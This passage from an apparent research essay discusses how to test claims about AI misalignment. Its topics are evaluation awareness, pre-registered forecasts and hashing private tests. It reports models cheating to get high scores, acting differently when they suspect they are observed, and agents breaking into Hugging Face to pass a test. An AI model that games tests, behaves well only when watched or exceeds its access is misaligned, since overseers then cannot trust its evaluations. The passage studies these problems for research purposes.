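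The two accounts may also concern different behaviour. A model that cheats to get a high score has no reason to stop just because it is being graded, which would explain why the clues had no effect, but a model that is secretly breaking a rule has more reason to stop when it suspects an observer, as in Hobbhahn's results. The kind of test that a model suspects may matter too. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its boundaries. Suppressing all awareness of being tested as if it were one quantity could therefore itself distort the results.

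For anyone who wants to know how a current model behaves, a model that suspects real use is a test is less of a problem than one that recognizes actual tests. Igor Ivanov, who designs tests for scheming, argues that these tests remain informative as long as the model can't distinguish them from real use. He considers the model's suspicion during real use an acceptable by-product.

It is a much bigger problem for a prediction about the model's successor. *Eval Awareness vs. Eval Paranoia* points out that the belief is false and that a smarter model might discard it. If the belief is what keeps Fable 5.2 honest, a later Fable could start cheating once it learns to tell tests from real work. This would be the kind of context disaster Arbital describes.

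*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists three ways to reduce the problem of models recognizing tests: making tests resemble real use, keeping information about tests out of the training data, and suppressing the models' awareness of being tested. Ivanov says he has made scheming tests that are indistinguishable from records of real use. For the capability test, researchers could also measure how well models of each size distinguish tests from real tasks. A fall in cheating would count fully against the graded claim only if that ability had not risen at the same time.

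### What would announcing predictions in advance settle?

Scientists in several fields register a study before running it, which means that they publish what they will measure and what they expect to find. Defenders and critics of the two claims could do the same. A useful registration would include:

- The threshold, as a list of measurable abilities or a score on a named test.
- The measure, including who will decide what counts as a violation.
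- The expected trend, with a probability for each possible result.
- The excuses that both sides will accept, such as evidence that a model never found the shortcut, and how they will check them.

This would address several of the critics' complaints, because a defender could not move the threshold after a model behaved well or use evidence for the graded claim to support the threshold claim. It would also prevent critics from dismissing a demonstration as artificial after agreeing to its design.

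The measure needs particular care because, according to *Eval Awareness vs. Eval Paranoia*, it is now much easier to build a misleading alignment test than to find a real failure. In one example, a model reviewing the security of a web application sent requests to internal network addresses. The test counted this as tampering, but the post argues that the model was doing its job by checking for a well-known security flaw. Experts in the relevant field could prevent such errors by classifying sample actions before anyone runs the test.

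The same post also says that finding a setting in which models clearly misbehave takes more effort with each generation. Researchers could measure this by recording the hours they spend per confirmed failure, and defenders and critics could register predictions about whether that number will rise or fall. A rise would be only weak evidence against the graded claim while developers keep training models against known failures and models may be learning to recognize tests.

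A published test can also end up in the next model's training data. Researchers could avoid this by keeping the test's description private and publishing only its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text. When they later release the description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed.

Testing the same prediction repeatedly can show quite quickly which side the evidence favours. Suppose five independent model series are tested, and each has an 80% chance of showing a rise in cheating if the graded claim is right, but a 30% chance if its critics are right. If four of the five show a rise, the odds in favour of the claim grow to about 14 times their earlier value. If only two do, the odds shrink to about a sixth of that value.

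Yudkowsky has resisted demands for such forecasts, arguing that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. In an online discussion of this argument, a defender gave the example of a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can predict when it will decay, but it will almost certainly have decayed after an hour. A critic answered that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can also predict where observers will see it on the way.

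The example of the atom supports registration more than it undermines it. The atom's half-life gives the probability that it will have decayed by any given time, 50% after one minute and 75% after two, and physicists know the half-life because they have watched many such atoms. A defender who is confident of the endpoint for strong AI could likewise give a probability of serious failure by each successive level of capability.

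Some defenders have come close to doing this. In an exchange about GPT-4, a critic asked when ordinary training on human feedback would stop working. The defender expected it to break down in systems that were highly aware of their situation, highly agentic and opaque. He or she added that these systems would not fail by stupidly taking requests too literally. At least two years later, the agents that attacked Hugging Face arguably had the first two properties. Their opacity is debatable, since investigators could follow much of their reasoning. Without an agreed measure of opacity, either side could claim that the prediction had come true or that its conditions had not yet arisen.

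Registering forecasts can't make the threshold claim testable on weak systems if its defenders say that no early signs of failure need appear. They would register the same forecast for those systems as someone who expects no systematic failure at any level, so no result from them could show who is right. If the defenders named a threshold, the claim could be tested only once a system had passed it.

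A defender can make the claim easier to disprove by predicting that weak systems will show no precursors, as in the forecast that AI will look great until it explodes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face to pass a test count against that prediction.
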